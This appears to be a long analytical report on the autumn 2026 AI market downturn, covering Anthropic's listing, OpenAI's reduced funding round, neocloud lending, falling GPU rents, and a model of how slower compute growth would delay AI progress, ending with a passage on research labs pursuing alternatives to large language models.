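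In early November, Democrats made large gains in the US midterm elections. Investors expected more regulation and a slower, more expensive data centre boom.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then resigned around November 12 amid revelations about an affair with a woman whom the US government had investigated for spying for China. Her company, Megaspeed International of Singapore, faces allegations of smuggling Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. He has since said he did not believe that he gave her confidential information or that she was a spy.

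Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, while Huang was still out of his job. Sold at $83, they opened at $111.50, closed at about $97, and fell below $83 on November 24, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. They had not risen in the rally that followed Huang's return the day before.

The market fell further the next morning, when Anthropic's shares dropped as low as $73.85 and the Nasdaq 100 was briefly 20% below its October record (CNA, 2026). An index of chip shares had lost more than 43% since June. Proposed tariffs and rising inflation had added to the selling, so not all of it reflected investors' views of AI.

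The Nasdaq 100 recovered 10% within a week, according to finanzen.at's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026). That would have left it roughly 12% below its record. On December 1, Anthropic closed at $110.76, while Nvidia was still about 34% below its October peak (The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026)).

A second drop came on December 4, when Nvidia fell 7.8% after a report that it would probably delay its quarterly filing. Other AI shares fell after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets. The neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and Iren each lost more than 11%, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). But Anthropic rose 4.1%, and The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) reports that most shares outside technology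 rose too. Investors were becoming choosier about AI companies but had not abandoned the stock market as a whole.

### What lower share prices did to Anthropic's cash

Anthropic lost no cash when its share price fell. Its offering raised $93.5 billion, including extra shares that the banks managing the sale had an option to buy. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who run the company, each sold those banks more than $280 million of their own shares, so a small part of the total may have gone to them rather than to the company. Even so, the proceeds exceed the $69.8 billion of commitments due in the twelve months after September.

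The market fall lowered the price of Anthropic's offering, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion instead of the up to $2 trillion it had hoped for. The timing was also lucky, because an offering planned for the following week would have coincided with the lowest prices of the autumn, and the banks might have postponed it. Many other AI and infrastructure companies have put off their listings until 2027. The fall has delayed their fundraising but has not reduced the money they already had.

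Share prices were also a poor guide to how much customers were spending. Shares in the server maker HPE fell 16.3% on November 24 after it raised its revenue forecast for the year. Dell, which also sells AI servers, raised its forecasts for the third time in 2026, and its shares fell 5.7% the next day. Both shares had risen a lot earlier in the year, so good results were not enough to keep them up. On December 4, chip shares were still up 32% for 2026.

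SoftBank is a more worrying case because it is one of OpenAI's main backers. Its shares had fallen more than 40% for the year by November 25, which could leave it with less to invest in OpenAI.

### OpenAI's smaller round

In September OpenAI set out to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By the end of October it had lowered the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. Investors had to pledge by October 30, but OpenAI was sure of only about $11 billion. That money had arrived by November 6, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*.

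Reports differ on how much OpenAI then secured. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* relays CNBC's mid-November figure of $15 billion, while later reports still give $11 billion. The round was unfinished in early December. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, which summarises the Financial Times, describes limited interest from investors and an unusual lack of interest among rich individuals.

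This is the clearest case of a frontier laboratory getting less money than it asked for. But the new valuation is 47% above the $852 billion at which OpenAI raised $122 billion in March. Investors rejected the price OpenAI wanted, but they did not refuse to fund frontier AI altogether. Many of the same institutions were considering Anthropic's offering at the time.

Some of the trouble was OpenAI's own. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in September the company told investors its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. At the end of November it was still about $50 billion, nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal target. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times,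 attributes much of the shortfall to a disappointing launch of GPT-6.2.

The article relies on unnamed sources. Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard as *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*, said it could not immediately verify the article but had also heard a figure of $50 billion for September. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that annualised revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing quickly, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. Both accounts could be true, since the doubling happened before the two flat months.

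OpenAI can probably survive a poor year for fundraising. It says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. If it could spend all of that and its adjusted operating loss stayed at $10.9 billion a quarter, the money would last about three years.

But OpenAI plans to spend much more, with computing commitments of around $750 billion by the end of the decade, or about $175 billion a year. Its forecast revenue of $105 billion in 2027 would not cover an average year of those commitments, even if sales started growing quickly again. Some of the commitments are reportedly not binding, so OpenAI could shrink its plans without defaulting. A long shortage of investors would then reduce its compute in later years, well before it ran out of cash.

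### Other private rounds and the nine-month estimate

Other private companies were still raising large sums in late November. The technology newsletter Newcomer reported that Sierra, which makes AI customer service agents, had raised over $1 billion at a $30 billion valuation. Cognition, which makes AI programming tools, was discussing a valuation of $75 billion. One investor had noticed some weakness in start-ups' earliest funding rounds, though a few of those were still very large.

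Venture capital usually reacts slowly to a fall in the stock market because funds raise money from pension funds, universities and other investors every few years, and can keep investing it through a bad few months. A founder told Newcomer that investors change their behaviour only when they start to doubt that they can raise their next fund, which he estimated takes about nine months. In 2022 technology shares fell early in the year, but private funding became scarce only later and remained so well into 2023.

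Nine months from October 6 would put a private downturn in July 2027. This is one person's estimate, based on a single precedent, so the downturn could come sooner or not at all. Still, it is a good reason not to take much comfort from funding rounds that closed in November, some of which investors had probably negotiated before the worst of the market fall.

### Loans to neoclouds

Borrowing became more expensive for almost everyone. On December 1, the US government was paying 5.05% on ten-year debt, according to Newsit's *Wall Street* (2026), and investors expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise interest rates again the following week. Companies normally pay more than the government, and lenders were also charging AI companies more for the risk.

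CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18% in late November, which means their price had fallen so far that a new buyer would earn almost 18% a year if CoreWeave paid everything it owed. The interest CoreWeave pays on those bonds stays the same, but it would probably have to offer a similar return to sell more bonds of the same kind. The price of insurance against default also reached record highs for CoreWeave, Oracle, SpaceX and Alphabet. Alphabet's record reflects a change in investors' mood more than a real danger of default, since its advertising business earns so much.

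Banks were still lending, though. Morgan Stanley and Mitsubishi UFJ were arranging a $4.5 billion loan for CoreWeave, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The Pump Before the Dump*, a personal newsletter (Waters, 2026). The loan is secured on chips and tied to a contract with Meta, so the banks are relying largely on Meta's ability to pay. A neocloud whose customers are start-ups could not offer banks as strong an assurance of repayment.

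Larger companies had more ways to raise money. On December 1, Amazon said it was seeking $13 billion by selling convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares, and its share price rose.

Nvidia does seem to have reduced its support. Waters reports that Nvidia cut its commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion in its November 17 results. The commitments now take effect only if the neocloud finds financing to buy the equipment. This makes them less useful for persuading a cautious bank to lend, because the neocloud needs the bank's money before it can count on Nvidia's.

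Nscale is one of the neoclouds that need more money. Its debt rose from $137 million to $5.5 billion in the three months to the end of September. If Nscale can't pay for its chips, Anthropic will have to replace the capacity it has contracted there.

### Why neoclouds want payment in advance

A neocloud used to borrow most of the price of its chips and repay the loan from its customers' monthly payments. Lenders now want more collateral, meaning property they can take if the borrower doesn't pay, and higher interest. The yearly payment on a loan that a company repays in n equal instalments at interest rate r is:

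payment = loan × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Repaying a five-year loan of $1 billion takes about $254 million a year at 8.5%, the highest rate in Anthropic's chip financing, and about $320 million a year at 18%. The 18% rate is pessimistic, because a loan secured on chips should cost less than CoreWeave's bonds, but it shows how quickly interest can use up a neocloud's profit.

If the customer pays $500 million at the start, the neocloud has to borrow only half as much. It collects $500 million less in rent later, but lenders can see that the customer is serious. Newcomer's three sources said that neoclouds were asking for as much as 50% of a contract in advance. Until recently, they had often asked for no advance payment.

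Inference start-ups, which run AI models (often freely available ones) for other businesses, suffer most from this. Most rent their chips and used to add more whenever demand rose, so they could grow without much capital. Fireworks, one of the largest, had annualised revenue of just over $1 billion in the summer. If a company of that size wanted a $2 billion contract, it might now have to find $1 billion, about a year's revenue, before it received any chips.

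A start-up that pays in advance also takes on a new risk. It has in effect lent money to the neocloud, without the claim on the chips that a bank would have, and could lose some of that money if the neocloud goes bankrupt.

Anthropic has the cash to pay deposits like these, and Google and Amazon own most of the chips they use. The new terms therefore give the richest companies an advantage over smaller ones that want the same chips. That would favour consolidation even if total compute kept growing.

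### Chip rental prices

While neoclouds were demanding deposits, the price of renting chips was falling. The two can happen together because a neocloud can cut the rent on a chip it already owns to keep it in use, but still needs money to buy the next one.

Most rental contracts are private, so every measure of the market is partial. Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing capacity, and the price tracker Ornn each publish an index. NOWnews's *AI算力市場變天？* relays an investigation by The Information that quotes people who had recently negotiated contracts. TradingCenter.it's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* gives the November figure from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks rents. The chips discussed below are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, though one unnamed executive refers only to the company's most advanced products.

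| Where the figure comes from | What it covers | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid Compute | B300 chips, end of October to November 24 | 7%, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour |
| Ornn | B200 chips on demand, November 8 to 24 | 8.8% |
| SemiAnalysis | B300 and GB300 contracts in November | 10% |
| Eugene Cheah, head of Featherless AI | Two chips on leases of three to five years | Up to 20% below October's average |
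| Unnamed executive at an inference company | Multi-year contracts in recent weeks | 30–40% |
| SpaceX | Smaller groups of chips | 20–35%, from about $15 to $10–12 an hour |

The indexes, which show a fall of 7–10%, are probably the best guide to the general market. The larger figures come from single negotiations or a single seller. According to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, SpaceX had been charging small customers much more than large ones, and its cut mainly brought the two prices closer together. Musk may be right that rents are still rising for the large groups of well-connected chips that a laboratory needs for training, but he has an interest in saying so because he is trying to sell them.

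Comparing one index with another is risky. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a typical advertised price of $3.53 an hour for Nvidia's older H100 in mid-October, 29% above the price in an index of transactions. That gap is much larger than November's fall in any of the three indexes.

Falling rents could mean that AI companies need less compute or can no longer pay for it. At a trading event for chip contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. Some of the sellers were AI companies trying to resell capacity they had already contracted for. But the November US rule on remote access had also changed supply. Ronit Jain, who runs Liquid Compute, said Asian neoclouds that had counted on Chinese customers were looking for American ones.

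Even after the fall, a B300 cost 58% more to rent than a year earlier, which suggests that demand had not collapsed. In the telecoms bust, the price of a New York–London connection fell by 97.5% in five years. Chip rents would have to fall much further before a researcher with a small budget could benefit as YouTube did from cheap fibre. A smaller fall would still be dangerous for the neoclouds, because their loan payments stay the same when the rents they charge go down.

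### Spending plans for 2027

Large technology companies kept increasing their investment after the market began to fall. Meta, Alphabet and Amazon all raised their spending plans around the end of October. On December 2, Alphabet's shares fell 2.8% after news that it would spend $17 billion on a new data centre campus in Georgia. Investors disliked the cost, but Alphabet does not need their approval for each project.

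Companies also kept signing new contracts. On December 1, the data centre company Hut 8 announced a $7.2 billion lease with an unnamed developer of frontier models. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the same day that the company's growth plans were intact despite the export rules and the trouble over Huang. The lease is better evidence than her statement, because it commits a customer to pay and she has an obvious interest in sounding confident.

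Some of the money is moving between suppliers. Waters cites a CNBC report that Microsoft is renting from fewer neoclouds and building more of its own data centres. A neocloud that Microsoft dropped would suddenly lose revenue, though Microsoft's total spending might not fall.

None of these announcements is a full budget for 2027. Large technology companies usually set out the coming year's capital expenditure with their annual results in late January and February, so they still have time to cut it. Spending could also fall in 2027 if local opposition or new laws delay data centres, even though the companies have plenty of money. Observers could easily mistake such a fall for a loss of confidence in AI.

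### Whether laboratories have cut research

This market coverage includes no report of a frontier laboratory cutting research, staff or a training run for lack of money by December 4. That is only weak evidence that no such cut took place, because most of the coverage is stock market news and a laboratory could move chips from research to paying customers without announcing it. OpenAI has the strongest reason to move chips this way, since its revenue has stopped growing while its losses keep increasing, but it has enough reserves that it doesn't have to act immediately.

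SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200 chips. SpaceX is offering them to others at around $5 per chip per hour, which would come to about $2.2 billion a year if they ran all the time. Anthropic seems more likely to be replacing old chips than saving money, because the H200 is from an older generation than Blackwell and the company had just raised $93.5 billion. Musk has said that Anthropic will probably keep renting from SpaceX and might want another 10 gigawatts.

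On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would also delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees to this work from the teams that develop and run its models, while smaller research projects continue.

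There is little reason to doubt the explanation Anthropic gave for the delay. The announcement could look like a response to the market because it came only five days after the company's shares reached their low, and a delay might help Anthropic financially if it used the waiting chips to serve customers. But the company had more cash than ever and was reassigning employees, not dismissing them. The training pauses at AI laboratories between July and September were also for safety, and they came before the market fell.

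Amodei says the delay could last beyond January if the safety work isn't ready. A delayed Claude release in 2027 would therefore be poor evidence that the market fall had slowed Anthropic's research.

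## How much progress would slow if spending on computing fell

A laboratory short of money can move chips from research to paying customers within weeks, but its long-term contracts for computing capacity would take years to run down. A downturn would therefore probably reduce the number of experiments before it made products worse. How much this would slow AI depends on how closely progress follows compute.

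### Which compute goes first

OpenAI was apparently making such choices well before the market fell. Its researchers have to ask executives for computing credits, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company said researchers not working on large language models were often refused credits or got too few to test their ideas. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account and said long-term research still received most of the company's compute. Both claims could be true if most of that research concerned language models.

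The pressure has since grown. *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* (Yildirim, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's executives have told staff to put revenue growth first.

Experiments are the easiest thing to cut because they use most of the research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. Suppose a laboratory with 100 units of research compute uses 10 for its final run and 90 for experiments, then loses half of the total. If it keeps the final run at 10 units, experiments fall from 90 units to 40. Its next model might still arrive on time and perform as planned, but later models would lack improvements that the missing experiments would have found.

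Suppliers can also withdraw compute. Either company can end the May 2026 contracts between SpaceX and Anthropic with 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes, so SpaceX could take chips back if another customer offered more.

### From compute to the length of tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew exponentially. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derived a simple relationship between time horizon and compute.

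They start with the training compute C and the efficiency of the algorithms, A. If researchers double A, the same chips achieve what previously took twice as many. The horizon Y depends on the product of the two:

Y = constant × (A × C)^γ

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454, so doubling the training compute makes the horizon about 37% longer. The growth rate of the horizon is then:

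growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

These are exponential growth rates. Halving one makes each doubling take twice as long, so compute that grew fourfold a year would grow twofold.

The next step explains where A comes from. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which need compute of their own, E. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The model represents both effects like this:

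growth of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

More experiments raise the top of the fraction, and past progress raises the bottom. If E keeps growing exponentially, A soon settles into steady growth, with the top and bottom rising at the same rate:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Finally, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of the total, so that C and E grow at the same rate as total research compute:

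growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

The horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute. They cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which makes the multiplier about 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon should double every 6.8 months, very close to the observed seven months.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes, which the companies trained with nearly the same methods. Comparing the sizes within each family shows how the horizon changes when C changes but A does not. If the model is right, each doubling of compute should lengthen the horizon by the same percentage, and that percentage should be the same in both families.

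This roughly held across a 10,000-fold range of compute. Whitfill and colleagues gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level and fitted a single slope to all 30 data points. The slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. That rose to 95% when they corrected for Meta training every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which made training less efficient for the smaller models.

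The test covers only two model families, and the researchers inferred Qwen's horizons from other benchmarks because they had no direct measurements. It also checks only the link between training compute and the horizon, so the equally important link between experiments and better algorithms remains an assumption.

The researchers then applied the model to OpenAI's own 2025 projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than on the past trend. This delay is longer because AI systems reach 80% reliability on a given task after they reach 50%, so more of the improvement has to happen in the years of slower growth.

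The largest models also gained slightly less from extra compute than the straight-line trend predicts. When the researchers allowed for this, the estimated delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

These delays could happen without a crash, because OpenAI was planning to spend more every year. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative, and OpenAI has changed its plans several times since, so the proportionality is more useful than the dates.

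### Two days to a month

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, or two working days. A horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, is 3.4 doublings away. At seven months per doubling, reaching it takes about 24 months. If the growth rate of compute halves, each doubling takes 14 months, and the same progress takes 47 months.

Compute would grow more slowly still if laboratories stopped increasing their spending and benefited only from better chips. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay from 2025, estimates that each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute every year. The table shows how long the improvement would take in each case, assuming that compute now grows fourfold a year. The last column starts from a faster trend, doubling every four months.

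| Growth of compute | Time to reach 167 hours, from a seven-month doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours, from a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year, as before | 24 months | 14 months |
| Twofold a year | 47 months | 27 months |
| 1.4-fold a year | 98 months | 56 months |

The faster trend shortens the delay in months, but it is hard to reconcile with the model. With a multiplier of 0.89, compute would have to grow about tenfold a year to double the horizon every four months. If horizons are doubling that quickly while compute grows only fourfold a year, something else is contributing, such as better reinforcement learning or AI systems that help with research. A compute slowdown would then slow progress less than the table suggests, unless the other cause also depended on more compute.

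### If compute stopped growing altogether

The proportional formula seems to imply that progress would stop if compute stayed flat. But that formula applies only while compute grows steadily. With flat compute, researchers would still have chips to run experiments on, so A would continue to rise, but more slowly as ideas became harder to find. If g₀ is its growth rate when compute stops growing, the efficiency after t years is:

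A = A₀ × (1 + β × g₀ × t)^(1/β)

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have been getting about 3.5 times as efficient each year, which makes g₀ about 1.25. They don't estimate β separately. If β is 1, efficiency would reach 2.25 times its starting level after one year and 3.5 times after two, compared with 3.5 and 12 times at the current rate. The horizon would take nearly three years to double from 16 hours to 32, and another 13 years to reach 64. If β is 0.5, the first doubling would take just under two years and the second about four more.

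Both results depend on a rough model, but in both, progress slows a lot without stopping. The difference between 13 years and four also shows how little anyone knows about the effects of a long period of flat compute.

If compute fell, existing models would not get worse, because a laboratory can keep using weights it has already trained. But with half the training compute, it would need algorithms twice as efficient just to match its last model, and it would have fewer chips for finding them. On the same assumptions, doubling efficiency would take between 11 and 19 months. A laboratory could avoid the initial loss by preserving the compute for its final training run, but it would then have to cut experiments further.

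### AI systems as researchers

The model assumes that a shortage of experiments holds back research more than a shortage of researchers, so adding human researchers makes little difference. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that if staff numbers kept rising as before, halving the growth of compute would reduce the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Staff numbers probably would not keep rising at that rate in a downturn.

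AI systems that do research could matter more, since better models might find better algorithms, which would produce still better models. If this loop were strong enough, progress could accelerate without any more compute, and the proportional relationship would no longer hold.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much gains in AI capability would have to increase research effort for the feedback loop between them to sustain itself. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises the score by about 4.5 points. To sustain the loop, that gain would have to roughly double research effort, so each point would have to increase effort by about 15%.

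They estimate that recent models raise productivity by 9% for each additional point they score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have reported that a later Claude model makes them four times as productive. If all of that gain came over those 16 points, productivity rose by 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms would increase research effort by only about 50%.

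The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. But the gain seems to be rising, and an average over 16 points could hide a much stronger effect in the newest models. On present evidence, AI researchers would make up for only part of the compute lost in a slowdown.

AI models that do research also need chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. In a downturn, these models would compete for chips with experiments and paying customers.

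### Improvements that only work at large scale

Some better algorithms may be much less useful without large amounts of compute. If so, the model overestimates how much progress would continue with flat compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier research had estimated that language model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from small models to measure how much each had contributed, and found that together these accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

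The researchers then compared transformers with LSTMs, the neural networks that many language researchers had used before. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, whereas most later improvements gave about the same gain at every size the researchers tested.

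Extending these trends to the large training runs of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The gain is only about 20-fold on a budget of 10¹⁶ operations, which is tiny by current standards. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the larger gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The benefits of both changes increase with compute.

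Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme formula:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A again, to 20, adds nothing without more compute. If T also rises to 20, capability rises to 400. If progress worked this way, researchers could keep inventing better algorithms through a downturn but wouldn't benefit from them until they had more chips.

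The evidence is still disputed. Anson Ho and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analysed hundreds of published models and found that changes in how performance improves with scale had contributed very little. But later models were usually larger too, which makes it hard to separate the effects of better algorithms and size. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments address this problem more directly, but their largest model had only 29 million weights, so they had to extrapolate to computing budgets many thousands of times larger. Their work also does not cover the reinforcement learning behind much recent progress.

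Some dependence on scale seems likely, though less than their extrapolation suggests. It would also make new methods harder to find, because an idea that looks mediocre in a small test might be excellent in a large one, and researchers with small budgets could not tell. A downturn could therefore keep researchers from noticing a better method, unless that method needed much less compute from the start.

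### Taking chips from everyone else

Even if the world produced fewer new chips, the frontier laboratories could keep increasing their compute for a while by taking a larger share of the world's total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, or 10–15% of the compute then in operation. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20%. Even with xAI and the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta included, the share was probably less than half. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos and posts, run smaller companies' models, or do other work that has little to do with frontier AI.

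OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. At those rates, two companies growing as fast as OpenAI that together start with 20% of the world's compute would have 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. If a downturn cut the world's growth to twofold a year while the two companies still grew fourfold, their share would double every year, rising from 20% to 80% in two years.

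This would partly protect the richest laboratories from a downturn, particularly if struggling neoclouds had chips to rent out. But Meta is unlikely to give up the chips it uses to choose advertisements, and many small groups of chips in different places are poorly suited to a large training run. The laboratories would also need money for the chips when their own investors might be leaving. Anthropic has enough cash to pay for them for a time, but OpenAI would find it harder.

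Laboratories can delay a slowdown in frontier AI by taking chips from other users, but only for a few years. After that, their compute can't grow faster than the world's total.

### A delay of months or of many years

In a discussion on AI writer Benjamin Todd's newsletter, one reader argued that a crash would hurt AI more than the dot-com crash hurt the internet, because both compute and the number of researchers depend on fast-growing investment. Todd agreed that a large, lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot. But he said share prices could crash without such a fall, since the large technology companies earn steady revenue from other businesses. He added that past investment had already paid for much of the coming growth in compute, so a cut might take a couple of years to have its full effect. By then, new advances might have brought investors back. The reader was persuaded and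 became less worried about a downward spiral. Todd had become a little less confident, because more of the spending now relied on debt.

The more pessimistic *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the compute of the largest training systems will grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. If spending then stops rising, compute would grow about 1.4-fold a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years. A commenter thought growth would be nearer 1.56-fold a year, partly because chip makers would have to accept lower profits. At that rate, the increase would take about 17 years.

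Much of this disagreement is about how long money would stay scarce. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the delay after growth recovers is:

delay = length of the downturn × share of compute growth lost

A two-year downturn that halves the growth rate of compute delays later milestones by one year. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year during those two years, the delay would be about 18 months. If growth stayed that slow for ten years, the delay would be between seven and eight years. The formula does not include any catching up afterwards, which could be substantial. If a crash halved the price of chips, a laboratory could double its compute for the same money and recover about six months of growth at the fourfold annual rate.

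The effects would also be delayed. Another commenter on the essay made an informed guess that if laboratories immediately stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its current rate. The laboratories would learn to use what they had more carefully. The estimate is consistent with the long delivery times in the laboratories' contracts.

A short crash like the one in autumn 2026 would therefore probably delay progress by months, if it reduced compute at all. The pessimistic estimates become plausible if investors stay away from AI for most of a decade, which is more likely if AI also fails to earn enough to pay for its own growth.

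### Limits that need no crash

Compute growth could slow even with willing investors, because bigger projects take longer to build. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long companies have to wait for new compute at different levels of investment:

| How a company gets more compute | Investment | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
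| Building a data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre and its power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Expanding an existing chip factory | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait for a project. Investors also like to see what one project earns before they pay for the next, so a longer wait delays every later project. On this reasoning, a company on course to have a trillion dollars' worth of compute in 2030 would not have it until about 2035.

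Epoch AI expected this slowdown to begin soon, but OpenAI's president later testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. One reason may be that a laboratory can rent data centres that others have already built, as Anthropic did when it took over xAI's Colossus 1. Long construction times will matter more as fewer such sites remain.

Chip supply is also limited by memory and packaging. An AI chip needs fast memory packaged closely with its processor, and a shortage of either the memory or the packaging can delay chips that are otherwise finished. In the discussion of *Slowdown After 2028*, a commenter estimated that AI used only 5–10% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of these processors. Memory and packaging limited how quickly AI could use the rest. Once AI uses up the spare capacity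 on those lines, further growth will depend on new factories.

Electricity is harder to buy quickly. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects to have more than 10 in 2027. Large American power plants have usually taken two to six years to build. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

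Funding could also run short without a market panic. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI calculates that once frontier laboratories can no longer take compute from others, continued fourfold growth in their compute would require this spending to more than double every year. It considers that possible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, the growth of frontier compute will slow within a few years.

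Chip prices can help distinguish these causes. If factories or power plants can't keep up with demand, chip rents rise, as they did by about 30% in early 2026. Rents fall if buyers run out of money. November's fall may therefore be a warning that funding is running short, though the new export rule may explain part of it. Where supply is the tighter limit, a moderate loss of funding would lower chip prices before it reduced the number of chips that laboratories could use.

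## Who funds alternatives to large language models, and what a downturn does to them

A funding shortage could turn AI toward a different method only if someone were already developing one. Several prominent researchers are trying to develop alternatives to large language models, mostly at neolabs, which are start-ups that raise money for AI research before they have a product or revenue. A downturn could help them by making chips cheaper and staff easier to hire. But neolabs depend on investors even more than the frontier laboratories do, and the two often share the same investors.

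### Five research bets

Yann LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs in Paris. He considers large language models a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). AMI Labs builds world models, which predict how a physical scene will change.

Predicting every point of a video image would waste effort on details nobody can foresee, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. LeCun's design, JEPA, predicts a summary of the scene instead. An encoder network E turns a video frame x into a short list of numbers. A second network, P, estimates the next frame's list from the current one and the action a:

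error = ‖P(E(xₜ), aₜ) − E(xₜ₊₁)‖²

A small colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, while its summary might have a thousand. IO+'s *Europe’s $1B AI bet* (2026) gives the example of a bouncing ball: a self-driving car has to predict its path but not its texture. The prediction error would be zero if every frame had the same summary, so researchers have to prevent this, for example with a penalty when the summaries vary too little.

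To act, the system predicts where several sequences of actions would lead and chooses the one that ends closest to its goal. In 2025, researchers at Meta trained a model of this kind, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then direct robot arms to pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training recordings.

David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to build systems that learn from their own experience, without human text. City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup* quotes him comparing human data to a fossil fuel. Frontier laboratories also use reinforcement learning, but on models that have already learned from human text.

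A simple form of learning from experience keeps an estimate V of how well things will go from each situation s. After an action leads to a reward r and a new situation s′, the program corrects the estimate:

new V(s) = V(s) + α × (r + V(s′) − V(s))

Suppose a position in a game has an estimated value of 0.5, and the next move leads to a position valued at 0.7, with no immediate reward. If α is 0.1, the first estimate rises to 0.52. Over many games, the final results change the estimates for the opening moves.

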